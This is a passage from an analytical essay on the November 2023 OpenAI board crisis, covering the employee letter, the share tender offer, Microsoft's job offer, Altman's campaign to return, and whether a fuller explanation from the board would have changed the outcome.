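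By midday on Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman were back in OpenAI's offices for talks. Fortune (2023) reported that a group of executives and investors, including Murati, wanted the board to reinstate Altman and resign. The talks had stalled over who would sit on the board and what its role would be. By then the two sides were arguing mainly about control of the company, which an explanation of the firing would not have settled.

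Murati rehired Altman, and the directors replaced her with Shear that evening. Shear was poorly placed to win over the staff because he had not seen the evidence himself. The board had appointed two interim CEOs in three days, and neither made the board's case against Altman to employees. Fortune reported on 22 November that Shear lasted 72 hours and said he was "deeply pleased" with the result, which suggests he did not think the board was right to hold out.

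### The staff letter

Employees had a letter to the board ready by Sunday night. In the text messages that Field describes, Altman asked Murati, who would be the first to sign it, whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep Altman's "hand" off artificial general intelligence. Altman therefore knew about the letter in advance, but that doesn't mean he was behind it, and hundreds of people still had to decide whether to sign.

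The letter became public on Monday 20 November. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, where Altman and Brockman were to lead a new subsidiary, unless the board resigned. Counts of the signatures differ mostly because people kept signing. Gulf News cited reports that as many as 500 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, an early figure from that Monday. A later count for the same day was 745, or about 97 per cent of the staff, and Field gives a total of more than 750 "within days". 凤凰网科技 gives a rounder figure of more than 700. TWiT says 770 employees signed, but that was roughly the whole workforce.

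The signatories complained mainly about how the board had acted. They wrote that the process of removing Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work", and that the directors had replaced Murati against the company's interests. They could hardly have disputed the grounds for the firing, because they did not know them. They did know that under Altman OpenAI had released ChatGPT and become one of the most valuable start-ups in the world. The board had offered only a general charge about candour and Sutskever's two thin examples, so even an employee who wanted to weigh the case fairly had very little evidence in the board's favour.

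Sutskever's signature probably hurt the directors more than any other. Murati told Kevin Scott about it on Monday morning and gave it as her reason for thinking they were "close to having the board resign". Altman and Brockman were already off the board, so Sutskever's change of side left only the three independent directors defending the decision. Fortune (2023) reported that he said he "deeply regrets" his part in it.

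Sutskever backed Altman's return after Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff and most of them threatened to leave, according to *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). The lack of an explanation was not his reason for changing sides. He had written much of the case against Altman himself, and he did not retract it. Piedmont Exedra (2026) quotes him calling the reversal "a Hail Mary", the American football term for a desperate last throw.

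Other signatures may have meant less than they seemed to. Wccftech, relaying a Business Insider report, wrote that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that most did not want to work for Microsoft. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Once most colleagues had signed and Altman looked likely to return, not signing was also risky. The letter is good evidence that employees wanted the crisis to end with Altman back in charge, but weaker evidence that 97 per cent of them trusted him or would have left.

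### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money. OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, in which investors led by Thrive Capital would buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees had few other ways to sell their shares. Fortune reported on 20 November that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December, that the investors had not yet wired the money, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

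Hagey gives a lot of weight to the employees' financial stake. "The employees were looking at millions of dollars each," she said in the podcast interview that TWiT summarised, and they reasoned that their equity would be worthless if Altman left, because he had the relationships with investors. One employee told Business Insider, according to DailyAI, that there were better chief executives than Altman, but that "millions and millions of dollars" depended on him. This employee already had doubts about Altman and still wanted him back. More evidence of his faults would probably have made little difference to anyone who thought the same way, though nobody knows how many did.

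The board's silence also made the financial loss harder for employees to accept. They could see what the firing would cost them, and the board had given them almost no reason to think it was worth it. Some might have accepted the loss if they had believed that Altman was misleading the directors about safety reviews.

Microsoft then gave OpenAI's employees an alternative to staying. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had its lawyers draw up papers for a new company by Saturday 18 November, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. The American Bazaar reported that they finished the legal work within 24 hours of the firing. While Altman was still negotiating his return, Nadella announced that he had hired Altman, Brockman and the three researchers who had resigned on Friday. Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of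 the staff. According to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats". It also gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. If the staff were going to follow Altman to Microsoft, keeping him out of OpenAI would leave the nonprofit in charge of very little, while the same people built the same technology at a company its directors did not control. Toner's reasoning doesn't depend on whether the accusations against Altman were true or whether employees knew about them.

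A better explanation from the board might have changed Microsoft's response a little. Nadella, who got no details from the directors, suspected that "jealousies" were involved, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But his main motives were commercial. He did not want Altman and Brockman to start a rival company or join Google or Musk's xAI, or recruiters to hire away OpenAI's researchers. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. He would have had the same worries if the board had sent him the whole Sutskever memo, unless it had persuaded him that Altman was not worth hiring.

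### Altman's campaign and the limits of the board's power

Altman worked hard to return. Farrow and Marantz report in their New Yorker investigation that he gathered a team at his San Francisco home, including lawyers, the communications consultant Chris Lehane, and Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky. Lehane encouraged him to be active on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. They also write that Altman insisted several times that every director who had supported the firing should resign. He sounded less determined in his messages to Murati, where he said he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

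Altman's allies spoke openly, while the directors' side of the story reached the public mostly through unnamed sources. Hundreds of employees joined an online campaign supporting him, posting hearts or the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Much of this support was surely sincere, since Altman had led the company through its most successful year and many staff had strong reasons to be grateful to him. But the directors would not describe what he had done wrong, which made it easier for employees to stay loyal to him.

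Hagey thinks more broadly that formal authority at OpenAI did not reliably show who held power. She told the TWiT hosts that Altman had no equity in the company but still had great influence over the board, and had spent a year fighting over its membership, often rejecting candidates and proposing his friends. Her explanation of the tender offer applies the same idea to investors, who could not vote on who ran OpenAI. Employees were counting on the investors' money and thought it would disappear if Altman left. The directors had an undisputed right to fire him, but they could not make the investors or the staff accept it.

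Microsoft's part in the settlement supports Hagey's account. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* cited people familiar with the company's thinking who said it wanted the directors to resign and OpenAI's governance to change. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. Bret Taylor, who became chairman, testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed its successors.

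The agreement that returned Altman to his job on 22 November included some concessions to the directors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, joined by Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, and Altman accepted an investigation.

### Whether an explanation on the first day would have helped

After Hagey's account came out, Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* asked whether it would have mattered if people had known the reasons at the time. There is a case that it would have, because the board's opponents wanted an explanation. The executives demanded one, Murati testified that the board "wasn't transparent" about the firing, and Shear wanted evidence before he would stay. On Friday, Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job and the staff had not organised. A detailed statement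 that afternoon, covering the startup fund and the allegedly false claims about safety approvals, would at least have forced Altman to answer specific charges before most employees had taken a side.

An explanation might not have helped the board, because the two executives who knew most about the evidence both signed the letter. Sutskever had compiled it, and the directors had taken Murati through their reasons before she signed. If the evidence did not keep them on the board's side, a summary seems unlikely to have won over several hundred people with shares to sell. Altman could also have answered some of the charges, as he later did over the fund. And if the statement had drawn on Murati's screenshots, she might have publicly disputed how the board used them, which would have left the board worse off.

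This objection is strong but not decisive, because neither Sutskever nor Murati signed on the ground that the accusations were false. Sutskever said he was trying to save the company. Murati has given much the same reason, most fully in an interview at a Bloomberg conference on 4 June 2026, transcribed as *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). She said she stood by the feedback she had given the directors, but had to act quickly once she saw that their decision could be catastrophic for OpenAI. Asked what would have happened if she hadn't, she said, "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded."

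Murati has an interest in giving that answer, because it makes what Toner described as a failure of nerve look like a rescue. Her messages from the time give it some support. On the Monday morning she asked Nadella to publicly support OpenAI's team, because it was important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. But the danger she describes was largely that employees would leave en masse, and her name was first on the letter threatening that they would. She may have been right that OpenAI was close to collapse by Monday, but she may also have helped to cause that danger.

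She also said in the interview that, in hindsight, she would have paused to understand the transition plan, which turned out not to exist. She said there had not been much thought about transparency or "bringing the team along" either. A public list of accusations would not have supplied any of this. The board would probably have had a better chance if it had briefed the senior executives and Microsoft before the announcement, and if Murati had been willing to say that she shared some of the concerns. The directors had reason to fear that Altman would find out and stop them. But if they could not get even Murati's open support beforehand, a fuller statement on Friday would probably have prolonged the argument by a few days without saving the decision.
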